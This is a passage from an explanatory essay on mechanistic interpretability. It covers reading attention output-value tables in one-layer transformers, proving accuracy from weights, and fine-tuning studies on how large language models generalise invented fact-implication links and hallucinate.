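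Some features also depend on how often a word occurs. One in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. The softmax makes this possible. Suppose a head divides its attention between a word and a start marker that has no effect on the output. If the word's score is 10 and the marker's is 0, a single copy of the word gets 99.995% of the attention, so further copies make almost no difference. If the word's score is 0 and the marker's is 5, one copy gets about 0.7% and two get about 1.3%. In this second case, the word's effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, although the output-value entry is the same in both.

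The results are good evidence that ordinary training produces competition in the first attention layer, although they concern features of single heads in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, rather than the whole network's predictions. They do not show how much of a one-layer model's accuracy would remain if we replaced the model with its skip-trigrams.

### Reading weights without the data

Shlegeris concludes more broadly from the four strings that we can't understand a model from its weights without knowing what text it processes. By this standard, a weight is understandable only if we can tell what it does without learning about the other weights or the data. An attention score of 0 for C fails this test because its effect depends on whether A or B is present.

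A language model might contain a head that makes related nouns more likely in news articles. Training could switch the head off in computer code by making it attend strongly to Python keywords that have no effect on the output. The noun skip-trigrams would be visible in the weights, but reading those skip-trigrams one by one would not show that they have no effect in Python files. The head is hypothetical, but the "twitter" feature works in a similar way.

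Olah agrees that data is useful, and compares it to having records of a program running while trying to reverse-engineer it. But the main aim is to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those it has seen, and an explanation that holds only for a narrow set of texts might fail on those inputs. Olah therefore prefers to describe the whole mechanism first and then work out which parts matter for particular data.

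One of Olah's reasons comes from an early, informal study of how language models do arithmetic. A neat explanation began to emerge when Olah looked only at arithmetic expressions, but it failed on the full range of training text because the components were also doing other things, which were often their main role. Shlegeris replied that the paper's account of heads that perform induction also describes only what they do on one kind of text. Olah partly disagreed, since most of these heads seem to do mainly induction.

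The facts-and-implications task gives some support to both sides. The test-implication block concerns prompts that never occur in training, so a description of the model on its training data would miss it. But the block is interesting only because we know which prompts were missing, and we can only learn that from the data.

More recent work suggests that typical examples can mislead too. In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic re-examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps to measure the width of lines of text. On a broad range of text, it also links the parts of long words and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that it linked the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither typical texts nor analysis of individual examples had revealed this limit,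 so the researchers needed inputs chosen to test the mechanism.

Methods that start from the weights often use data to interpret them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for short rules that predict where a single weight matters in computer code. For one weight involved in closing quotations, the best rule using only the current token scored −0.98. A rule that could also check the previous eight tokens scored 0.83, well above the paper's threshold for calling a weight interpretable. A quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string, so the weight's role is clear only in context. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the attention matrices of a small language model into simpler parts, then matches key parts with value parts by how often both matter at the same time. The paper says it has "barely scratched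 the surface" of attention in that model.

When an AI model was tested as a reader of weights, it found copying heads easily but had trouble identifying the training language. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small transformers trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. Kundu withheld the embeddings, so Claude could not match any weight to a token. In all 15 runs, Claude's list of copying heads included the one that measurements had identified. But Claude also named English as the training language all 15 times, following its prior expectations.

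That failure doesn't prove the information was missing. The experiment replicates a study by Takehi and colleagues in which, according to Kundu, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts on similar models.

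## Finding a block and testing that the model uses it

Huang and colleagues designed their own task, so they knew which subjects shared a city and could list them in an order that made the test-implication block visible. With an unfamiliar model, a researcher has to find such an order and then check that the model's answers depend on the block.

### Reading the table step by step

These steps use the sizes of the main facts-and-implications run, which had 80 subjects, 20 cities and 20 languages.

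1. Multiply the weights out to get each head's output-value table. With one-hot tokens, the output-value matrix is already the table.
2. Keep the rows and columns that can affect the answer. Here these are 40 rows for the answers and 83 columns for the subjects, the two relations and the end marker. If the softmax covered the whole vocabulary instead of only the answers, every row would have to stay, because any token could win.
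3. Multiply each column by the attention weight that the model gives its token.
4. List the subjects by group and the answers in matching order. In a random order, the diagonal breaks up into scattered dots that look like noise.
5. Average over tokens with the same role. The three test subjects from each city give one averaged column, and the 20 averaged columns meet the 20 languages in a 20-by-20 grid. The training subjects give a second grid.
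6. In each grid, subtract the average off-diagonal entry from the average diagonal entry, and compare the two results.
7. For every withheld prompt, compute the margin of the correct answer over each wrong one.

A block should be measured by its average diagonal entry minus its average off-diagonal entry, not by its overall average. In the theoretical solution, the block for the training subjects has 19/20 on the diagonal and −1/20 elsewhere, so its overall average is zero, the same as an empty block's, but the difference is 1. For the test subjects, the difference equals the block strength g calculated earlier. Because all the entries keep growing during training, the ratio of the test difference to the training difference is more useful than either number alone.

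The margin of the correct answer c over a wrong answer a is

margin = Σ α(token) × [W(c, token) − W(a, token)], summed over the tokens in the prompt

The 60 withheld prompts have 39 wrong answers each, which gives 2,340 margins. The smallest margin for each prompt matters more than the grid, because a grid can look right on average while individual subjects fail. The end marker has to stay in the sum because its column could favour one language over another.

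### What to remove before reading an entry

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same predictions. We can learn about the model's behaviour from a number in the weights only if that number is the same in every such set.

The entries of the separate output and value matrices fail this test. If R is a rotation, R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(W_O R)(W_V R)ᵀ = W_O R Rᵀ W_Vᵀ = W_O W_Vᵀ

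We can therefore rotate both matrices without changing the table. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the vectors that pass between layers, which have no preferred set of axes. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) gives an example from transformers trained separately on the same Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The models did their computation in three-dimensional subspaces that were nearly at right angles to each other, but the transition rules they learned had identical eigenvalues, which a comparison of their raw weights would have missed.

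In the table itself, adding a constant k to every answer in a column changes nothing, because margins are differences:

[W(c, s) + k] − [W(a, s) + k] = W(c, s) − W(a, s)

Subtracting each column's average over the answers removes this freedom. Adding a constant to only the language entries changes how languages compare with cities, but it can't help the model choose between languages. In merged-matrix models, training can push all 20 language entries in a test subject's column down together. A heatmap would then show a strongly coloured block that contains no information about which language is right. To find any such information, we should subtract each column's average over the language rows alone.

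We also saw that a model can move part of an answer's score from the subject columns to the relation columns. A difference of differences removes both kinds of offset if the subjects get equal attention. If Dan is a test subject from Tokyo, we can compute

[W(French, Carla) − W(Japanese, Carla)] − [W(French, Dan) − W(Japanese, Dan)]

In the small case worked by hand, this is 2 with separate matrices and 0 with a merged matrix.

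Linear attention adds another freedom, which is the reason for multiplying by the attention weights in the procedure. For any nonzero k,

α(token) × W(a, token) = [k α(token)] × [W(a, token) / k]

Since k can be negative, a diagonal of negative entries may raise the correct answers' scores if the attention weights are negative too. This can't happen with softmax attention, because its weights are always positive.

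Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector x, divides by its standard deviation s(x), multiplies by learned gains and adds learned biases b. If C is the matrix that subtracts the average, G holds the gains on its diagonal, and M is the next matrix, the result is

M [G C x / s(x) + b] = (M G C) x / s(x) + M b

We can therefore replace M with M G C and treat M b as a fixed offset, which leaves the division by s(x). Before the attention layer, x is a single token's embedding, so s(x) is fixed for each token (or for each token at each position, if the embedding includes position), and we can divide the token's column by it. Before the unembedding, x is the sum of everything in the prompt, so s(x) changes from prompt to prompt. Within a prompt, it divides all margins by the same positive number before the offsets are added. Without offsets, this division doesn't change the signs of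 the margins, but their sizes are not comparable between prompts.

### When the groups are unknown

Singular value decomposition is a natural first step. It writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v assigns a number to every input token, and each u assigns one to every output token. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the singular value decomposition to models that output the largest of four numbers. In the table of attention scores, the first singular value was about 7,800 and the second about 13. The first pattern was nearly constant across the tokens doing the attending and rose steadily with the size of the number attended to, so this single pattern captured the rule that the head attends more to larger numbers.

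Groups are harder to identify. For the main run, the separate-matrix solution has one singular value of 4.47 for the relations, 19 of 2.43 and 19 of 0.30. The repeated values suggest 20 groups, since 20 groups differ in 19 independent ways. But the directions for equal singular values are arbitrary, and each may mix all the cities. The merged-matrix solution has the same pattern, with 19 values of 2.07 and 19 of 0.83, so the number of strong directions doesn't show whether the test-implication block is filled.

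Weak structure can also disappear among the many small singular values. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* predicts this for the query-key matrix, where training recovers the target's directions in order of strength. A rare group might therefore leave no visible direction if training data is limited.

Clustering the columns recovers the groups more directly, but it can mislead. In the small merged-matrix solution, Carla's column has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with Ana's and −0.5 with a Tokyo test subject's. A clustering algorithm would put Carla and Ana together because both live in Paris, even though Carla's language entries are blank. It is safer to form the groups from the city rows and then look for a pattern in the language rows. Using the same entries for both steps would make even random numbers look somewhat organised. Clustering also assumes that groups exist, so in the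 largest-number models it would cut a smooth scale into arbitrary pieces. It also has trouble with tokens that belong to several groups.

To check whether a pattern is a coincidence, we can assign the test subjects to cities at random, leave the table unchanged, and recompute the difference between diagonal and off-diagonal entries. If random assignments rarely give a difference as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. This tests only the grouping we thought of. Shuffling the table's entries is a weaker check because it also destroys features unrelated to cities, such as the low rank that a narrow head imposes on its table. Untrained weights keep that low rank, but they are usually smaller than trained weights, so if we compare sizes, we can mistake growth for structure.

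Another useful check is whether the same pattern appears when the analysis is repeated from a different random starting point. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) split the weights of a four-block language model into parts twice, from different starting points, and got closely matching parts for two short lines of Python. But a pattern that reappears may still have no effect on the model's answers.

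### Why a visible block may do nothing

A head may never attend to the tokens in the block, or it may attend much more to other tokens. In a model with several heads, another head can cancel the block's effect. If one head adds 2 to French when it attends to "Carla" and another subtracts 2, the first head's table shows a clear link that has no net effect on the answer. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that delete information. These heads had output-value matrices with large negative eigenvalues and attended mainly to the current token. Elhage and colleagues caution that such heads may delete information only in some contexts.

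An empty block is equally ambiguous, because another head or a later layer may supply the answer. In a one-layer model, adding up the tables of all heads, each weighted by its attention, resolves the ambiguity. If the attention varies between prompts, each sum applies to only one prompt.

### Editing the block

Three experiments can show whether the model relies on a block.

| Experiment | Result if the model relies on the block | Other results |
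|---|---|---|
| Set the block to zero | Withheld languages drop to chance, while cities and trained languages stay right | No change: another path gives the answer, or the head ignores these tokens. Other answers fail: the block has further roles |
| Copy the block into a model that lacks it | The second model answers the withheld prompts | No improvement: the second model does not attend to these subjects, or something else outweighs the block |
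| Predict withheld answers from the table | Predicted margins match the model's own | A mismatch: other heads, changing attention or later layers contribute |

In the small case, setting the block to zero turns the separate-matrix table into the merged-matrix one. The three languages then tie for "Carla speaks", but "Carla lives in" still gives Paris. Copying the block into the merged-matrix table turns it back into the separate-matrix one. A more specific test is to swap Carla's language entries with Dan's. The model should then answer Japanese for Carla's language but still give Paris as her home. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause this error.

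We have to make these edits to the multiplied-out table. Carla's value vector contributes to both her city and her language, so setting it to zero would erase both. We also cannot copy rows of the value matrix from one model to another, because each model may have its own rotation. The table's entries don't depend on that rotation, so we can copy them, but we still need to rescale them if the second model gives the subjects different attention weights.

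Removing one part at a time can be misleading when parts cancel. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example in which each component outputs 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. One component gives the right answer, and two others copy the same irrelevant input. Removing either copy breaks the network, so both look essential, but the network stays correct if both are removed. Two attention heads that cancel each other would mislead us in the same way, so we should also remove them together.

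The effect of removing a part also depends on the value that replaces it. Hadad and colleagues searched small vision networks for circuits, which are subsets of components that reproduce the network's output when the other components are held fixed. When they fixed the others at zero or at their average, only 33% to 63% of the resulting circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed accurate across a continuous range of other values. A search that certified accuracy across the whole range succeeded every time and found circuits of similar size, but it took 3 to 90 minutes instead of under a second. For the test-implication block, zero is a fair replacement only after we have removed the constant offsets. Otherwise, setting the block to zero could also change how the languages compare with the cities.

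### Proving accuracy from the weights

With 60 withheld prompts, we can check every margin. Most tasks have too many inputs for that, and a sample of prompts could miss failures. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for calculations on the weights that guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs, without running the model on each one.

Their models read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one softmax attention head, learned embeddings of width 32 and no feedforward layer. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all sequences.

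The models attend to large numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. In the output-value table, the diagonal entry is on average about 22 higher than the others, so a number mostly raises its own logit. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. Position hardly matters, because setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

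A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation can never return more than a model's true accuracy. The other is a record of that calculation for a particular model, which a computer can check. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations. The researchers tried 102 strategies, and these are the average results for five of them:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
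|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Bound parts of the model separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the query-key matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Also bound the rest of that matrix factor by factor | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Unexplained dimensions count the numbers that a proof has to look up because no known rule predicts them. The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the model is right whenever the smaller numbers (apart from the last one in the sequence) are all equal, it is also right when they differ. The researchers therefore only had to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other.

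Proofs that take less computation lose accuracy because they combine worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose one part of the model contributes y to a margin and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without this correction, the third strategy guarantees only 34.9%.

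These percentages are lower bounds, so a model with a guarantee of 70% may get more than 70% of sequences right. The savings in computation also grow with the size of the task. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the second strategy guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

The output-value table was the part the researchers could not shorten, so every strategy had to multiply it out in full. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the model copies 64 different numbers using factors with a width of only 32. The finished table is easy to read, but it doesn't explain how the smaller matrices produce it.

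### Leftover weights

After removing the strongest patterns from the query-key matrix, the researchers still had to show that the remainder could not make the head attend to the wrong number. In the model they examined most closely, the remainder changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the remainder is too small to make the head attend to the wrong one.

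Proving this with little computation is much harder, because the remainder is a product of four matrices. The singular values of the product gave a bound of 10.7, and those of the individual factors gave 43. The factors' Frobenius norms gave 2,732, which is more than the difference in score between 0 and 63. The best method that avoided multiplying out all four matrices gave 5.67. A version that needed even less computation gave 97, about 14 times the difference in score between neighbouring numbers.

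The factors looked like noise, and real noise tends to cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with more layers, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't accumulate.

However, the leftover weights were not entirely random, and a pattern too faint to notice in the entries of the four factors showed up in their product. When the researchers shuffled those entries, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the real value was about four standard deviations above that average. The errors were larger for larger numbers, perhaps because the runner-up is usually further away when the maximum is large, so errors there do less harm.

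The bounds also measure how well an explanation fits. Among proofs of the same type, bounds tended to be tighter for models with a more dominant first pattern in the query-key matrix. Across all types the trend reverses, because the researchers used additional understanding mainly to shorten the proofs, which loosened the bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general test of explanations, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the shortness of the proof to measure simplicity.

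The theorems concern exact real numbers, but computers round, so these calculations are not yet fully formal proofs. Gross and colleagues think existing methods can bound the rounding errors but leave that to future work.

### Later work on guarantees

Researchers have extended the approach to feedforward layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how such a layer helps a network add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) says that this explanation makes it possible to bound the network's error in time proportional to its size.

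Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare their explanation of networks that combine permutations with two different explanations from earlier papers. They built an idealised network from their own explanation, calculated its margins, and checked whether the real network was close enough to give the same answers. For permutations of five objects, this method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, a weaker bound could mean that the explanation is incomplete or only that the bound is too loose.

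For language models, guarantees are still much narrower. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies simpler networks trained to imitate parts of a language model with a few readable features, and calculates how far such a substitute could depart from GPT-2 when synonyms replace words in a given sentence. Retraining the substitute for one layer cut the certified error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were certain to survive the change of words. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, since even a single synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The method certifies one layer at a time, around particular sentences, because current verification tools cannot handle the full model.

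Another option is to estimate typical behaviour, which gives up certainty. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how the weights of a feedforward network transform the statistics of its inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this method estimated the expected loss more efficiently than running the network on random samples. Unlike a worst-case proof, such an estimate can account for errors that cancel, but it does not rule out rare failures.

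## Fine-tuning experiments on large language models

Researchers can test one prediction of the one-layer account without looking at any weights. If a model learns two linked facts about some people and only the first fact about others, it should supply the second fact for the others too, even when the link makes no sense. Huang and colleagues tested this on five language models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model, continuing its training on a small new dataset.

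### Five links, one of them true

The dataset had 100 invented names and five fact-implication pairs, with 20 names assigned to each pair. The training sentences gave the fact for everyone but the implication for only four people per pair. The researchers repeated this with five kinds of link. The first linked cities to the languages people speak there. The second shuffled those languages, so that people in Paris speak Mandarin and people in Berlin speak French. The other three linked countries to programming languages, professions to disliked colours, and sports to music. In the country version, for example, Daniel Gray was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly.

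For each of the 80 people whose implication was missing from the training data, the model ranked ten candidates, the five facts and the five implications, by probability. A rank of 0 means that the right answer came first. These are the mean ranks over three runs, with standard errors in brackets:

| Link | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | OLMo-7B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
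| City, true language | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.01) |
| City, shuffled language | 0.19 (0.20) | 1.18 (0.61) | 2.10 (0.01) | 1.33 (0.49) | 4.55 (2.33) |
| Country, programming language | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.10) | 1.48 (0.52) | 0.15 (0.13) | 3.63 (1.10) |
| Profession, colour | 1.64 (0.01) | 0.93 (0.21) | 1.15 (0.56) | 1.84 (0.23) | 0.82 (0.34) |
| Sport, music | 0.56 (0.01) | 0.63 (0.22) | 1.28 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.08) |

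The true link gave almost perfect scores in every model. The invented links gave anything from 0.15 to 4.55.

### How close the scores are to guessing

A model that ranks languages ahead of cities but ignores the person's name gets a mean rank of exactly 2.0, because the five implications take ranks 0 to 4 and each is right for the same number of people. This is a better baseline than the 4.5 expected from a random order of all ten candidates, since a model can infer from the word "speaks" that a language should follow. For the shuffled languages, a model that still ranks the true language first would average 2.5 if it ordered the other four arbitrarily.

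Of the 20 mean-rank scores for invented links, ten are below 1, seven are between 1 and 2, and three are above 2. If a model got some people right and guessed among the implications for the rest, a score of 0.19 would mean it got about 90% right, and a score of 1.84 about 8%. These percentages can't be confirmed from the mean rank alone, because a model that always ranked the right answer second would score 1, the same as one that got half the people right and guessed for the rest.

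The way Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate also makes the results look better than they are. They tried six rates for each model and link and reported the result with the best test rank. Suppose a model had learned nothing about the link and gave everyone from the same city the same arbitrary order of implications. The average of three such runs would usually be within 0.4 of 2.0, but the best of six independent averages would be about 1.5. Scores between 1.5 and 2 are therefore weak evidence of a learned link. Choosing the best of six rates could not plausibly produce scores near 0.2, so at least some models extended some meaningless links to new people.

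With four training subjects for every 16 test subjects, the one-layer theory's bound on the margin is 0.5, so the right answer should eventually rank first for every subject. The theory also predicts the same result for all five links, because it treats words as symbols without meaning. The scores fit neither prediction, but the theory describes very long training and these runs had only 100 steps. At the growth rate worked out earlier, a margin of strength 0.5 needs about 10,000 steps to get as large as the training margins get in 100. Fine-tuning also starts from pretrained weights, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the true link was easier to learn because it agrees with what the models had already learned.

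### The same test with real names

A second test used 500 real names from PopQA, a large set of factual questions. Huang and colleagues paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and included both facts for half of the people. With ten implications, a model that ignores the name gets an average rank of 4.5. Gemma averaged 0.68, Mistral 1.36, OLMo 1.41, Llama 2.29 and Qwen 3.30. The standard error given for Llama, 4.26, must be a mistake, because three non-negative ranks that average 2.29 can't have a standard error above 2.29.

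Apart from Llama's, whose reliability is unclear, these scores are all below the level expected from guessing, and Gemma's is far below it. The theory predicts a stronger link when half of the people have both facts than when a fifth do. But this test also had more names, more pairs and a question-and-answer format, so it can't show that the larger share made the difference.

### One mechanism for inference and hallucination

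Huang and colleagues conclude that correct inference and hallucination come from a single mechanism. On this view, a model extends a link to new people in the same way whether the link is real or an accident of the training data.

This has to be true of the one-layer model, whose tokens have no meaning. It is an open question for a large model, partly because the true link doesn't have to come from the fine-tuning data. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", but on none about the languages these people speak. The model still learned to rank Japanese highly as the language of people in John Doe's city. An invented link can't work this way, because nothing in the pretraining data connects Brazil with Assembly. A defender of the one-layer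 account could reply that the many real people in the pretraining text serve as the training subjects.

Trying to separate inference from hallucination would give better evidence on whether they share a mechanism. If disabling part of a model stopped it from extending invented links but not from extending newly learned true ones, the two behaviours would not share a mechanism in that part. It would also count against a shared mechanism if the two responded differently to the share of people with both facts, after controlling for the strength of the pretrained link. Huang and colleagues report neither test on the large models.

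Their use of "hallucination" is also narrow. Daniel Gray does not exist, so no fact about his programming language contradicts the model's answer. The training data contained 20 people who fitted the pattern and no exceptions, so a person shown the same data might well make the same guess. The test with real names is closer to the usual meaning, because those people have real sports and birthplaces.

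### Recall in two steps

Feng and colleagues explain the true-link result with two steps inside the network. Early layers map John Doe to Tokyo, and later layers map Tokyo to Japanese. The second step already exists, so fine-tuning only has to store the new fact where the first step can use it.

To test this, they froze some of OLMo's 32 layers while fine-tuning the rest. One dataset needed the new fact in the first step, as with John Doe's language. The other needed it in the second step. There the model learned who the mayor of Tokyo is and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple. The mean ranks on the inferences were:

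| Frozen layers | New fact in the first step | New fact in the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

Without any fine-tuning, the ranks were 9.25 and 9.50. In all three rows, the model recalled the new facts perfectly. The depth at which it stored a fact did not affect recall but determined which inferences it could draw. A one-layer model has only one place to store a fact, so a theory of such models can't predict this effect of depth.

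The order of the training data mattered too. Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that saw the "dax" sentences first, or both kinds mixed together, could later infer the animal for new people. Models that saw the animals first did much worse, although they had learned the same sentences. The proposed reason is that a model must already know John's city to learn to get the animal from it, and otherwise can only memorise the animal.

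The one-layer theorems cover training on all the data together, so they don't predict the effect of training order. Even the animals-first models improved slightly on new people, which Feng and colleagues attribute to an additional, unknown mechanism. The shared vectors of the one-layer model could be that mechanism. If Ana's vector already points towards French, training on "Ana lives in Paris" pulls the vector for Paris in the same direction, and the model would then partly associate a new Parisian with French. The experiments don't test this explanation.

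The experiments show that the city-to-animal step is reusable. The researchers took the change in weights from learning the animals after the cities and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The mean rank of the animals that matched the new cities fell from 9.13 to 1.13. With the change from learning the animals alone, the mean rank was only 8.38. The first change also carried over some of the original answers, so the model had partly memorised them as well.

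### Linear structure from before fine-tuning

Another explanation is based on the logits. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, found that a single matrix can roughly convert a Llama 3 model's logits for "X lives in the city of" into its logits for "X lives in the country of", whoever X is. When they fine-tuned a model on someone's city, its answer for the country changed to match in 54% of cases, compared with less than 1% by chance.

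The matrix also helps predict the errors. It links Indianapolis more strongly to India than to the USA, and a model that learned that someone lives in Indianapolis then placed them in India. The conversion from "X+1=" to "X+2=" was even more regular, but the matrix mostly copied the number, and none of the updates gave the right sum. The one-layer theory can't predict particular mistakes like these, because it assumes no prior similarity between words.

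Peng and colleagues trace the effect to the vocabulary embeddings. They replaced everything between a model's embeddings and its output with an average and one small feedforward network, then trained this network on matching cities and countries. It inferred the right country for 98% of new people, but for 23% when the countries were shuffled. In the one-layer model of Huang and colleagues, shuffling would change nothing, though all five of their large models scored worse on shuffled languages than on true ones. Gemma's score of 0.19 suggests that a full network can sometimes overcome the mismatch.

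In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) ran a closely related test on eleven more recent models, including Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3.8-27B. They took a relation that the models knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". Then they taught the models the labels of some places, without mentioning continents, and asked for the labels of others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich.

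Whether this worked depended on the relation. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a simple linear classifier could read each relation's answers from the model's internal vectors for the names. Across 70 relations, this measure correlated with accuracy on new names at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. How well the model could state the original answers correlated less strongly, at 0.63 to 0.74. The classifier also helped predict the models' mistakes. When a model answered incorrectly, its answer was among the classifier's top three 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers.

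This result is the best support for the central idea of the one-layer account. Names that share an answer also share a direction in the model's vectors, and an arbitrary label attached to some of them spreads to the rest. The result also adds the condition that a fact must be stored in a form that new learning can use, which may not be the case even when a large model knows the fact. The evidence is still a correlation, across relations, between how easy a relation is to read and how well the model generalises. A stronger test would make a relation easier or harder to read and check whether generalisation changed.

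### False answers without a linked fact

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model answered the same question correctly before. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-1.5B on a mixture of known and unknown facts lowered its accuracy on other known facts by about 15 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning on known facts alone did not.

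The damage depended on the names. The researchers taught the model countries for up to a million invented places. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", accuracy on real places fell by as much as 39 points. When they were random identifiers, it fell by 4 points at most. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the associative memory of Nichani and colleagues, in which learning a new fact changes the scores for an old name in proportion to

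(effect on the answer) × (overlap between the new name's vector and the old name's vector)

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its prediction for Milan towards Greece. This error involves no second fact, so an accidental link between two relations can't cause it. If a single mechanism causes both kinds of error, it must be more general, such as overlap between vectors, which lets Carla share Ana's language and also lets the new fact about Bergadena change the prediction for Milan.

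One of their remedies, a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier copy, could be used to test this. It cut the forgetting from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts. If the penalty did not also reduce inference from linked facts, the two effects would be at least partly separable.

Attention alone may cause some errors. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found that learning unknown facts reduced both attention to the person's name in later questions and accuracy. Penalizing changes to the attention layers' outputs reduced the errors on the affected type of question. The proof that the test-implication block fills up doesn't cover this effect, because it holds the attention fixed. According to *Understanding Finetuning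 for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), training on little-known facts can similarly lead a model to ignore the name and give a generic, plausible answer. Such a model would score about 2.0 on the five-link test, so a score near 2 doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to store the link.

Dang and colleagues also found that the errors spread mainly through shared wording. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was the same, but by only 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording. An account based on which facts occur together would not predict this.

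Even one-layer theories can make different predictions about how fine-tuning affects false answers. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), the model stores facts in a feedforward layer and hallucinates when fine-tuning covers too few of the ways in which pretraining expressed them. More varied fine-tuning should therefore reduce false answers. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, by contrast, more examples of an accidental link make false answers more likely.

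### Same answers, different weights

Several of these experiments suggest that large models store much of what they learn outside the output-value weights. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by training only small additions to its feedforward layers. The attention weights did not change, but the model still drew conclusions that its training data did not state. For example, after learning to choose risky options, it described itself as risk-seeking.

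The additions mostly acted like one fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and training such a vector directly worked about as well or better. A single vector for all prompts could not give different people different languages. But for tasks about a disguised city or function, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, which is closer to the one-layer picture of one vector per subject. They suggest the vector activates a concept the model already has. That could explain the true city-language link, but a model has no existing concept that joins Brazil to Assembly.

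Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned 1% of the new facts when they trained only its attention layers, which include the output-value weights, and 94% when they trained only its feedforward layers. Attention may still play some part in storage, since Feng and colleagues found that late attention heads held some of the new information. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* identifies two routes by which models retrieve fine-tuned facts, one at the name and one at the last token before the answer. Either route can be enough on its own, though the model sometimes needs both.

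A lookup in the feedforward layers and a filled test-implication block would both put the right answer first, so the ranks from the five models can't distinguish between them.

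## Reading attention weights in larger transformers

To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to look at the weights. Every attention head in a large model has an output-value matrix, so we can multiply it by the embedding and unembedding to get a table, just as in a one-layer model. But the table is harder to interpret when other layers come before and after the head.

### Heads that feed other heads

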